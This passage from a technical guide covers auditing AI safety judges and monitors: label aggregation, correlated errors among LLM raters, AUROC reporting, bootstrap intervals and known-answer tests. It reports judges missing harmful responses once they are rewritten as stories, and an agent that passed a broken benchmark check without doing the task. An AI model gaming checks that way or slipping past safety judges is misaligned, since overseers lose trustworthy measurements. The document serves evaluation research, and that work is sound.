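print(pd.crosstab(both["rater_1"], both["rater_2"]))
print(cohen_kappa_score(both["rater_1"], both["rater_2"]))
```

The first number matters because "cannot tell" votes tend to fall on difficult records, and leaving those out makes agreement look better.

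### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight, even if one is much more careful than the others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing any true answers. Its motivating case was patient records, where different people may record different answers for the same patient.

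Suppose three raters label 1,000 records, half of them harmful. Rater A is right on 90% of each class, and B and C on 70%, with independent mistakes. On average, the votes would be:

| Who votes "harmful" | Records | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 225 | harmful |
| A and B | 105 | harmful |
| A and C | 105 | harmful |
| B and C | 65 | harmful |
| A only | 65 | benign |
| B only | 105 | benign |
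| C only | 105 | benign |
| Nobody | 225 | benign |

The analyst has only these votes, and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the majority labels, which make 500 records harmful.
2. Estimate the base rate and each rater's error rates as if those labels were correct. Rater A agrees with 87% of them, and B and C each agree with 79%.
3. Use these rates to calculate how likely each record is to be harmful. When only A votes "harmful", the votes have a probability of 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.038 if the record is harmful and 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.081 if it is benign. With a base rate of 50%, the record has a 32% chance of being harmful.
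4. Estimate the rates again, counting that record as 0.32 of a harmful record and 0.68 of a benign one. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

On the second pass, the estimated accuracies are 85% for A and 74% for B and C, and the record's chance of being harmful rises to 41%. That chance passes 50% on the seventh pass and settles at 62%, with estimated accuracies of 90% for A and 70% for B and C. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". The final labels match A's even when B and C outvote A, which reduces the share of wrong labels from 13.2% to 10%.

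This works because A agrees with each of B and C on 66% of the records, but B and C agree with each other on only 58%. If the raters make mistakes independently, A must be the most accurate. If the set is also balanced and both kinds of mistake are equally common, we can calculate the accuracies by hand. If we define a rater's edge as twice their accuracy minus 1, then the product of two raters' edges is twice their agreement minus 1. The products are 0.32 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.16 for B and C. The square of A's edge is therefore 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64, so A's edge is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%.

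The same arithmetic gives wrong estimates when raters' mistakes aren't independent. Suppose C copies B. A still agrees with each of them 66% of the time, but B and C always agree. The estimated accuracies are then 100% for B and C and 66% for A, so the worst labels get all the weight. A safety team could cause this by using two raters that share a base model and a prompt.

The formal assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the true label is fixed, one rater's vote gives no further information about another's. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) points out that majority voting relies on this assumption too, and that shared training data, architectures and prompts make it doubtful for language models. The paper gives an example with three raters in which the inferred label is almost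 certainly wrong even though the analyst knows each rater's error rate exactly. Its methods model the dependence between raters and did better than the standard ones on three real datasets, including one on toxicity.

Even when raters' mistakes are independent, their votes alone don't determine which class is which. The votes fit equally well if you swap "harmful" and "benign" throughout and reverse every rater's error rates. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses agreement with the majority vote to choose between the two labellings. This is reasonable if most raters are better than chance, but otherwise it reverses all the gold labels.

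Two raters are also too few for the method to work from votes alone. Their votes form four combinations, which give three independent proportions, but the method has to estimate five unknowns (the base rate and two error rates for each rater). Three raters give seven independent proportions for seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used only two raters, both language models, and started the estimation from 400 human-labelled examples.

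Dawid–Skene is most useful when at least three raters differ clearly in their errors and have little in common. Otherwise, a majority vote followed by human adjudication is simpler to explain and usually good enough. In either case, the auditor should compare the two sets of labels and read some of the records where they differ.

### Language models as raters

Language models can label thousands of records cheaply, so teams will want to use them. In OpenAI's check of SWE-Bench Pro, models and people reviewed the same tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. Agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249.

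When the agents assigned a category of fault, the engineers' categories overlapped with it in 74% of cases. This figure measures agreement, not accuracy, and isn't corrected for chance. The engineers also chose several categories for one task more often, which makes overlap more likely. The biggest difference was in the category for tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents' for 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the comparison can't show how many faults the filter missed. It suggests that agents can do much of the searching but people should make the final decision on each label.

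A bigger problem arises when models replace the whole panel, because they often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label was the majority vote of 100 people. The models' majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models' mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%, and all nine would have been expected to be wrong together on fewer than one item. They were all wrong on 51. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

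Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of raters ÷ (1 + (number of raters − 1) × average correlation)

With nine raters and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18 effective independent raters. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The corresponding figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across three datasets, so people also shared mistakes, but less often. The Dawid–Skene method and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes.

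*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem on safety data. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better response in 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human safety preferences. Their average accuracy was 71%, but their majority vote was right on only 68% of pairs. The correlation between their errors was 0.60, which makes the three models worth about 1.4 independent votes. On another benchmark, choosing models from different companies didn't help much, because their errors were about as correlated as those of models from the same company.

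Some of these shared errors may be wrong gold labels. If three good models all contradict a label, the label could be wrong, yet it would count as an error shared by all three. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the reference labels at random barely changed the correlation for their open-weight models, but wrong labels in a real dataset are unlikely to be random. Kohli's results are less exposed to this problem because each gold label combines 100 human votes.

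Pan and colleagues have five language models vote on whether a response is harmful, and send any 3–2 split to manual review. People therefore review the cases where the models disagree most, but they never see a mistake shared by four or five models. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also among the models the benchmark tests, so it helps to grade its own responses. To catch shared mistakes, a team using this design would also need people to review a random sample of the 5–0 and 4–1 votes.

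Human labels for such a sample can also be used to correct for the models' error rates, though this may not save any work. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) paired models so that one checked the other's answers to multiple-choice questions. They calculated how many human labels it would take to estimate the second model's accuracy, either directly or by calibrating the checker. Calibration needed fewer labels in only 6 of 56 pairs, even under favourable assumptions. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it checked GPT-5.5, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy directly. GPT-5.5 was usually correct, so a checker that accepted nearly every answer could be right most of the time without being good at spotting errors.

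For teams that still want a panel of models, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that it is usually better to use human labels to calibrate every model on the panel than to pick the few most accurate ones. The judge under test and closely related models should stay off the panel, for the reasons given in the section on leaks.

### Estimating *a* and *b*

The auditor can now estimate *a* and *b* as described earlier, by counting how many labels changed in a random sample of records with each old label. If the sample includes extra records where the judge and the label disagreed, the auditor also needs to apply the weights from the previous section.

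The *ATBench* audit, for example, changed four labels from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe, leaving 503 safe and 497 unsafe records. There must have been 500 of each before, so *a* is 4/500, or 0.8%, and *b* is 1/500, or 0.2%. Errors this rare would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to 0.896. The real rates may be higher, because the reviewers could see the old labels.

The raters' own mistakes also affect these estimates. Suppose a panel of three relabels 200 records from each class and changes 24 "harmful" labels and 8 "benign" ones. The apparent rates are 12% and 4%, and the formula would correct a reported AUROC of 0.84 to 0.905. But if the panel is wrong on 2.8% of records in each class, some of those changes are mistakes. When its mistakes are unrelated to the old labels:

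apparent *a* = *a* × (1 − F) + (1 − *a*) × (1 − T)

apparent *b* = *b* × T + (1 − *b*) × F

Here T and F are the panel's true and false positive rates, 0.972 and 0.028. Solving for the real rates gives *a* = 9.7% and *b* = 1.3%, and the corrected AUROC is 0.88. The panel's mistakes had raised *a* + *b* from 0.11 to 0.16. A single rater who is right 90% of the time would cause a larger error. Even if every old label were correct, that rater would change 10% of the labels in each class, and the corrected AUROC would be 0.925 when the true value is 0.84.

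To find T and F, the auditor can have experts check some of the panel's labels, or use the Dawid–Skene estimates if independence is plausible. Sampling error also adds uncertainty. With 200 records from each class, the 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.17 for *a* + *b*, and from about 0.86 to 0.91 for the corrected AUROC. These intervals don't include uncertainty about T and F or the reported AUROC.

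Like any labeller's mistakes, the panel's distort the measured AUROC more when positives are rare. If 2% of all records are harmful and the panel relabels the whole set, more than half of its "harmful" labels will be wrong, and a judge with a true AUROC of 0.90 will score about 0.67 against those labels. A second panel can reduce this error with little extra work by rechecking only the records the first one called harmful, about 5% of the total. If the second panel is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first panel's, the judge's measured AUROC rises to about 0.88.

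Mistakes that the raters share with the original labeller instead lower the estimates of *a* and *b*. If the same model relabels the records with the same prompt and settings, it will change almost no labels, and both estimates will be close to zero however many labels are wrong. Low estimates are therefore convincing only if the raters had no part in the original labelling and couldn't see its results.

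## Reporting AUROC on the full set and on subsets

After relabelling, an auditor has two sets of gold labels and a record of which labels the raters disputed. The same scores can therefore give several AUROCs, and the report's author could present only the most flattering one. The report should give them all, with the number of records used to compute each.

### One row for each set of records

Suppose an evaluator sends 250 prompts to two response models, X and Y, once as a direct request and once inside a jailbreak. This gives 1,000 responses. The judge rates each one low, medium or high risk. Three raters relabel them all, and an adjudicator settles the disputes. The results might look like this:

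| Records and labels | Harmful | Benign | Excluded | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, original labels | 310 | 690 | 0 | 0.852 |
| Full set, corrected labels | 300 | 700 | 0 | 0.880 |
| Consensus subset | 240 | 600 | 160 | 0.936 |
| Source 1 | 150 | 350 | 0 | 0.894 |
| Source 2 | 150 | 350 | 0 | 0.866 |
| Direct requests | 90 | 410 | 0 | 0.975 |
| Jailbreaks | 210 | 290 | 0 | 0.778 |
| Response model X | 180 | 320 | 0 | 0.915 |
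| Response model Y | 120 | 380 | 0 | 0.833 |

The last six rows use the corrected labels. The row with the original labels is worth keeping because outsiders can reproduce it from the public files and compare it with earlier papers. The difference between the first two rows shows how much the corrections changed the AUROC.

For each row, the report should give the number of excluded records in each class, even when it is zero, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the evaluator dropped anything. The full set includes replies that the program couldn't parse, with scores filled in under a rule chosen beforehand. The consensus subset leaves out 60 harmful and 100 benign responses.

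The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the results. With twenty small groups, one or two will probably have a low AUROC by chance, and the evaluator could easily invent an explanation for the low values afterwards.

### The consensus subset and the disputed records

The consensus subset contains the 840 responses on which all three raters agreed. This table shows how the judge scored them, and how it scored the disputed ones:

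| | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raters said harmful | 192 | 36 | 12 | 240 |
| All raters said benign | 24 | 96 | 480 | 600 |
| Disputed, settled as harmful | 20 | 25 | 15 | 60 |
| Disputed, settled as benign | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

The judge's AUROC is 0.936 on the consensus subset but 0.53 on the disputed responses alone. In the full set, 31% of the harmful–benign pairs include at least one disputed response, which brings the AUROC down to 0.880. With real data, judges also usually have a higher AUROC on the consensus subset than on the full set, because texts that human raters disagree on tend to be hard for judges.

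The AUROC of 0.53 may mean that the judge is bad at borderline cases, or that the adjudicator's decisions are so close to arbitrary that no judge could match them. The consensus subset mostly avoids this ambiguity, so it is a better test of how the judge handles clear-cut cases. A judge that gets 0.80 there is misranking some texts that three people found easy, and wrong labels are unlikely to explain this unless the raters share a misconception. But 0.936 would be misleading as the main result, because a deployed judge will also see borderline responses.

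The raters' votes alone should define the subset. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) instead built a set called ReliableBench by keeping the 41 of 100 harmful requests on which four judges had been most accurate. The judges' average accuracy rose from 57% to 70%, but selecting on accuracy guarantees a rise. The set may still be useful for comparing attacks, because judge errors interfere less, but a judge's accuracy on it doesn't show how accurate the judge is elsewhere.

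The report should also give the AUROC with all the disputed responses counted as harmful, and again with all of them counted as benign. For the 160 disputed responses here, the two figures are 0.872 and 0.898. The adjudicated figure of 0.880 lies between them, so a stricter or more lenient rubric would change the AUROC little.

The AUROC could fall outside the range between these two figures. It could be as low as 0.805 if the disputed responses with high scores were benign and those with low scores were harmful, and as high as 0.942 in the opposite case. An evaluator who claims that one judge beats another by 0.02 should check whether the claim holds across this wider range.

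Some judges also have a middle category. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that can label a text "controversial". Its strict mode counts such texts as unsafe, and its loose mode counts them as safe. The report gives results for both modes, which is good practice, but the model's average score uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. A deployer has to pick a mode without knowing the labels, so the averages for each fixed mode are more informative.

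### Pooled and within-group AUROC

In the example, the full-set AUROC lies between those of the two response models. This doesn't always happen, because the full set also contains pairs that take a harmful response from one model and a benign response from the other. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) writes the relationship as:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-group AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-group AUROC

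Here λ is the share of pairs in which both records come from the same group. The between-group AUROC can be higher or lower than every within-group AUROC, so the pooled AUROC can also fall outside the within-group range.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the pooled AUROC is higher than the AUROC within each task. A coding agent attempted two tasks ten times each, failing once on the easy task and nine times on the hard one. A monitor that ignores what the agent does could give every run of the easy task a score of 0.1 and every run of the hard task 0.9. All the scores within each task would then be tied, so the AUROC for each task would be 0.50. Pooling the 20 runs would give 100 pairs of a failure and a success, with 81 in the right order and 18 tied, so the pooled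 AUROC would be 0.90.

A safety judge could get a high pooled AUROC by recognizing dangerous prompts and ignoring the responses. In large test sets, same-prompt pairs are so rare that they hardly affect the pooled AUROC. In the benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, over 99.93% of pairs came from different combinations of task and model. A predictor based only on task difficulty reached an AUROC of up to 0.945 pooled, but 0.50 within tasks. Monitors that used the early part of a run reached only 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks, well below the level of about 0.84 to 0.93 at which stopping runs early began to bring a net benefit. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found a similar gap for a measure of language models' confidence, with an AUROC of 0.799 pooled and 0.583 for answers to the same question.

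If the groups are prompts and a test set has only one response per prompt, λ is zero and the within-prompt AUROC is undefined. To find out whether a judge's scores depend on the responses, an evaluator therefore needs several responses to each prompt, including both harmful and benign responses for at least some prompts.

The pooled figure can also be lower than every group's. Suppose a judge gives higher scores to everything written by a model with a dramatic style:

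| Response model | Scores of harmful responses | Scores of benign responses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain style | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.10 | 1 |
| Dramatic style | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.60 | 1 |
| Both models together | | | 0.75 |

The judge orders each model's responses perfectly. It gets four of the 16 pooled pairs wrong, and in all four the harmful response is in the plain style and the benign one is in the dramatic style. If the plain model had eight harmful and two benign responses, and the dramatic model had two harmful and eight benign, the pooled AUROC would be 0.36.

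*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) recommends reporting the two cross-group AUROCs separately, which shows where such an offset is. In the example, the AUROC is 0 for harmful plain responses against benign dramatic ones, and 1 for harmful dramatic responses against benign plain ones, so the judge scores dramatic responses too high relative to plain ones.

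A company that applies one threshold to traffic from both models needs the pooled AUROC, because the offset will hurt its results, while a company that runs only one of them needs that model's within-group AUROC. *When No Benchmark Exists* compares safe models with versions whose refusals had been removed, and computes a separate AUROC for each model size so that differences in capability aren't mistaken for differences in safety.

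The mix of groups can change which of two judges looks better. If both models above have the same base rate and the plain one supplies a share w of the responses, the judge with the offset has a pooled AUROC of 1 − w(1 − w). This is 0.75 for an equal mix and 0.91 if one model supplies 90% of the responses. A rival judge with an AUROC of 0.85 both within and between models would win on the equal mix and lose on the 90% mix, although it is worse on each model separately. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) found some such reversals in a set of language-model results, but they were sensitive to how the answers were labelled and the scores calibrated.

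### Judges on unfamiliar attacks, models and styles

The rows for attack types and response models can reveal serious failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four models under five attacks, then compared four safety judges with those labels. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. For direct requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Both sets had equal numbers of harmful and benign responses, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

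These results come from an unusually hard subset. To save labelling effort, the researchers first ran the StrongREJECT judge on every response and labelled only those it flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are the easiest benign responses to classify. Suppose the flagged responses are 10% of all benign ones, and another judge has an AUROC of 0.55 when separating harmful responses from these and 0.98 when separating them from the rest. Its AUROC against all the benign responses would be 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.94. A judge can therefore be near chance on this subset and still have a high AUROC on a full set.

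Wrong labels seem unlikely to explain figures this low. A review of 90 labels upheld 95% of them. Even if the labellers had wrongly marked 5% of harmless responses as harmful, those errors would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.82, according to the label-error formula. A difference in definitions could matter more, because the labellers counted any partial compliance as harmful, including instructions that wouldn't work.

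The paper also shows why a report should include counts. It lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the labelled set and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, so the percentages are swapped relative to the counts. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that the most harmless rating was the most common. Readers given only the percentages would have thought that StrongREJECT's flags were usually correct.

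A judge's accuracy can change when only the writing style of a response changes. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 benign responses as bullet points, news reports or stories. A new round of human labelling agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. The HarmBench judge missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories, an increase of 0.24 in its false negative rate. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges tested.

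Some of the change was a shift in the scores that barely reduced ranking ability. WildGuard missed six harmful stories instead of one, but its false alarms fell from six to three. Its AUROC, calculated with the formula for yes/no verdicts, fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. Llama Guard 3 shifted in the opposite direction, missing one harmful story instead of two and raising nine false alarms instead of six. With only 50 responses in each class, differences of a few responses could be due to chance.

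Pooling can also hide a weakness that doesn't show in a per-model AUROC. Over all the human-labelled StrongREJECT responses, the detector Jev and the benchmark's own scorer each had a kappa of about 0.81. On the responses from GPT-3.5, the two had equal AUROCs, but Jev's kappa was 0.668 and the scorer's was 0.790. Guo and colleagues tried every threshold for Jev, and the best one raised its kappa only to 0.688. A table by response model therefore needs a metric such as kappa, calculated at the threshold in use, as well as an AUROC.

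### Intervals that respect the prompts

Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, so 1,000 responses to 250 prompts carry less information than 1,000 responses to different prompts. A confidence interval has to allow for this, and the usual method is a bootstrap over prompts. The program draws 250 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each, and computes the AUROC. It repeats this about 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

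An extreme case shows how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose a set has 300 harmful and 700 benign responses and an AUROC of 0.88, but the four responses to each prompt always share a score and a label. Then the set really contains 250 independent observations. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives these approximate intervals:

| Unit treated as independent | Number | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
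| Prompts | 250 | 0.827 to 0.933 |
| Responses | 1,000 | 0.854 to 0.906 |
| Rows after a fan-out on the prompt | 4,000 | 0.867 to 0.893 |

In the last row, a join on the prompt text has repeated every response four times. The AUROC is still 0.88 because the labels never vary within a prompt, but the interval is a quarter of its correct width. A bootstrap over prompts would still give the first interval, because all copies of a response enter or leave the sample together.

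To compare two judges, the evaluator should run both on the same records and bootstrap the difference:

```python
groups = [g for _, g in joined.groupby("prompt")]
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
diffs = []
for _ in range(2000):
    pick = rng.integers(len(groups), size=len(groups))
    s = pd.concat([groups[i] for i in pick])
    diffs.append(roc_auc_score(s["y"], s["judge_1"])
                 - roc_auc_score(s["y"], s["judge_2"]))
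print(np.percentile(diffs, [2.5, 97.5]))
```

Computing the difference between two judges' AUROCs on the same resamples is more precise than comparing two separate intervals, because an unusually easy sample of prompts raises both AUROCs and its effect mostly cancels in the difference. Suppose two judges have AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.85, each with a standard error of 0.0135, and the AUROCs have a correlation of 0.7 across resamples. The paired interval for the difference is about 0.01 to 0.05. Treating the two results as independent would give −0.01 to 0.07, which includes zero, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the judges can't be told apart.

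Guo and colleagues report paired intervals of this kind, resampling the prompts. On the pooled StrongREJECT responses, Jev's AUROC was 0.042 higher than that of the benchmark's scorer (interval 0.016 to 0.070). On the GPT-3.5 responses, its kappa was 0.121 lower (interval 0.034 to 0.205). Neither interval includes zero, so both the better ranking overall and the worse agreement on GPT-3.5 are probably real.

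The bootstrap fails on very small or perfectly separated groups. *When No Benchmark Exists* reports an AUROC of 1.00 for some comparisons of 10 safe and 10 unsafe runs. Every resample of perfectly separated scores is also perfectly separated, so the bootstrap interval is 1.00 to 1.00, however few runs there are. Guo and colleagues excluded benchmarks with fewer than five records in the smaller class from their summaries. For groups that small, the report should give the counts and leave the AUROC blank.

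### The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate

A monitor that checks a million harmless messages a day and wrongly flags 1% of them produces 10,000 false alarms. Most deployers can't handle a higher rate, so they care about the far left of the ROC curve, which contributes only a small part of the area under it.

Two judges with an AUROC of 0.90 can perform very differently at a low false-positive rate. Suppose the first scores 80% of harmful texts above every benign text and the other 20% at random among the benign ones. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches about 80% of harmful texts.

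The second judge also has an AUROC of 0.90. It scores 80% of benign texts below every harmful text but can't distinguish the other 20% from harmful ones. A threshold that flags 1% of all benign texts flags 5% of that confusing group, and therefore only 5% of harmful texts. The judge would be almost useless to a deployer with a strict limit on false alarms.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreak prompts on twelve types of attack and found cases with a high AUROC but a low true-positive rate for a particular attack. It recommends reporting the true-positive rate for each attack at a stated low false-positive rate, with AUROC as a supplement.

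The false-positive rate has to be measured on realistic traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of harmless instructions. With Llama-2 as the underlying model, the same threshold flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 20.0% from WildChat, which both contain real users' messages. A model update can have a similar effect. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* found that one guardrail's false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% at an unchanged threshold, the largest rise it reports. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 main comparisons.

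Measuring a low false-positive rate also requires many benign records. With 700 of them, a 1% rate means 7 false alarms, and the 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.5% to 2.0%. The evaluator should set the threshold on one set of benign records and measure the false-positive rate on another, because the rate on the first set will match the target automatically. A coarse judge may be unable to reach the target. In the example with 1,000 responses, flagging only "high" ratings gives a false-positive rate of 7.7%, and the only stricter choice is to flag nothing. The report should then give the true-positive rate at 7.7%, which is 71%.

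### Why an AUROC can't correct an attack success rate

Many papers use a judge to estimate an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful response. If the judge makes mistakes, the share it flags will usually be wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate − F) ÷ (T − F)

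T is the judge's sensitivity, another name for the true positive rate, and F is the false positive rate, or 1 minus the specificity. Both depend on the threshold, which the AUROC leaves out. Suppose the judge from the example rates responses to a new attack:

| What counts as flagged | T | F | Flagged rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High only | 0.707 | 0.077 | 30.0% | 35.4% |
| Medium or high | 0.910 | 0.271 | 49.7% | 35.4% |

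The judge's AUROC is 0.880 in both rows. The flagged rate is too low in one row and too high in the other, so no formula based on the AUROC alone could correct both rates.

T and F also have to come from responses similar to the ones being corrected for. If the new attack is a jailbreak, they should come from the jailbreak row of the results table. For "high" ratings they are 0.629 and 0.166, which changes the corrected rate from 35% to 29%. Lee and colleagues allow the base rate to differ between the labelled and unlabelled responses, but their method requires T and F to be the same in both. If the judge treats groups such as short and long responses differently, they suggest estimating T and F separately for each group.

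*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful). In one comparison, this moved the Best-of-N attack from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful responses that the judge missed. The paper's labels can't be used to estimate those because they cover only flagged responses.

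Precision also depends on the base rate, so it doesn't carry over from one attack to another. For the judge in the example, 79.7% of the "high" ratings are correct. Applying that figure to the new attack gives a success rate of 24%, when the true rate is 35%. For a weak attack with a true rate of 5%, the judge would flag 10.9% of responses, and the same correction would give 8.7%. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured this effect with a detector of economic announcements in price data. The share of false detections was 0%, 9% and 81.7% for three kinds of announcement, and 59% for all three combined.

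False alarms matter much more when an attack makes repeated attempts. Papers often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of several responses to a request. If a judge wrongly flags 7.7% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of ten harmless responses 55% of the time. Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. The evaluator should therefore keep every flagged response and have people check several for each request.

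Correcting for the judge's errors also takes a fair number of human labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and flags 30% of responses, getting a confidence interval narrower than 0.1 takes about 200 labelled examples, even with unlimited unlabelled responses. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 0.85 before the corrected estimate can be more precise than an estimate from having people label the same number of responses directly. With a weaker judge, the evaluator should have people label a random sample of the attack's responses and report the rate found there.

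## Testing the pipeline with known answers, and one audit worked through

Each check so far covers one step of an evaluation, and an auditor can skip a step or write its check wrongly. A known-answer test covers the whole program. The auditor replaces the judge or some of the records with stand-ins whose correct results they know in advance, and runs everything else as usual.

Builders of benchmarks for AI agents already use such tests. *Anchor* (2026) ran a reference solution on each of its 300 tasks and got full marks on all 300. It also ran the scorer with no agent, which reveals tasks that start out solved. The checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) includes both a solver that can complete every task and a result for a trivial agent. The equivalents for a safety judge are an oracle judge and a random judge.

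### An oracle judge and a random judge

An oracle judge looks up each record's gold label and returns it as the score. Every record labelled harmful then outranks every record labelled benign, so the AUROC must be 1. A random judge returns a random number, which should give an AUROC of about 0.5.

In the code below, *evaluate* stands for the team's whole program, from sending the records to computing the metric. It returns the number of scored rows and the AUROC.

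```python
gold = labels.set_index("id")["gold"]
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)

def oracle(record):
    return "0.9" if gold[record["id"]] == "harmful" else "0.1"

def random_judge(record):
    return f"{rng.random():.6f}"

rows, auroc = evaluate(oracle)
assert rows == expected and auroc == 1

runs = [evaluate(random_judge)[1] for _ in range(100)]
print(np.mean(runs), min(runs), max(runs))
```

Both stand-ins reply with text in the real judge's format, so the parser has to read it. The oracle does its own lookup by identifier, because if it took labels from the program's joined table, it would copy any mismatch and still get an AUROC of 1.

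The oracle's AUROC must be exactly 1 before rounding. In the earlier file with all 300 harmful records first, moving the labels by one row barely changed a real judge's AUROC. The same shift lowers the oracle's AUROC to 0.998, which proves there is a fault, but a program that prints two decimal places would show 1.00.

Some metrics don't allow such a strict test. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compare the internal representations of speech models with the acoustics of vowels. As a control, they put the acoustic reference through the same steps as a model and compared it with itself. It scored 0.99997, so someone has to decide whether the missing 0.00003 matters, a judgement that isn't needed when checking an oracle's AUROC.

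A single random run varies as much as the shuffled labels did earlier, but with 300 harmful and 700 benign records, the average of 100 runs should be between about 0.496 and 0.504. A program that picks the score direction from the labels would fail this check, because its average would be 0.516. It would also never print a value below 0.5.

The table shows how various faults change the results for the ten responses from the first section. The last column uses the ten original scores instead of the judge's replies.

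| Fault | Oracle | Random, on average | Ten known scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Labels moved down one row | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.458 |
| Only the last label kept for each prompt | 0.563 | 0.5 | 0.313 |
| Classes reversed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Scores and labels sorted separately | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Direction chosen from the labels | 1 | 0.66 | 0.875 |
| Scores turned into yes/no verdicts | 1 | 0.5 | 0.792 |
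| Record 9 dropped | 1 | 0.5 | 0.944 |
| Gold labels of records 3 and 4 wrong | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The oracle run exposes mismatched and reversed labels, which the random run can't detect because random scores have an average AUROC of 0.5 against any labels. The oracle run can't detect scores being turned into verdicts, because an oracle gives only two scores. A set of known scores with a middling AUROC can detect this.

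None of the three runs detects wrong gold labels. The oracle takes its scores from the same labels that the program uses to compute the AUROC, so its scores match the labels even if every label is wrong. The oracle also passes when the labels describe an older set of responses saved under the same identifiers.

The stand-ins also ignore the prompt, so they can't reveal a gold label that has leaked into it. To test for this, the auditor swaps the gold labels of some records before the program builds its prompts, then runs the real judge on them again. If the scores change by more than they do between ordinary runs, the judge is receiving the labels.

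### Why a test that should fail is useful

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited a benchmark in which AI agents handle customers' requests by changing a shop's database. To find out what the database should look like afterwards, the benchmark's scorer carries out the reference solution on it and leaves those changes in place. The benchmark's own program doesn't read the database again, so its results are right. But Chen's program scored each episode after it had ended, when the database already held the reference solution's changes, so it compared the reference solution with itself.

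An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check. Correcting the fault lowered the success rate over 4,320 episodes from 94.3% to 65.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which originally had the highest rate, dropped to third of four, although its original lead was small enough to be due to chance.

Chen also planted seven kinds of fault in the scorer to see which tests would catch them. Without the tests that an idle or bluffing agent should fail, some versions of three kinds would have gone undetected. Removing the test that the reference solution should pass would have let no additional faults through, because other tests caught the same ones. An evaluator who plans only an oracle run should therefore add a random one.

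### Planted records and deliberate faults
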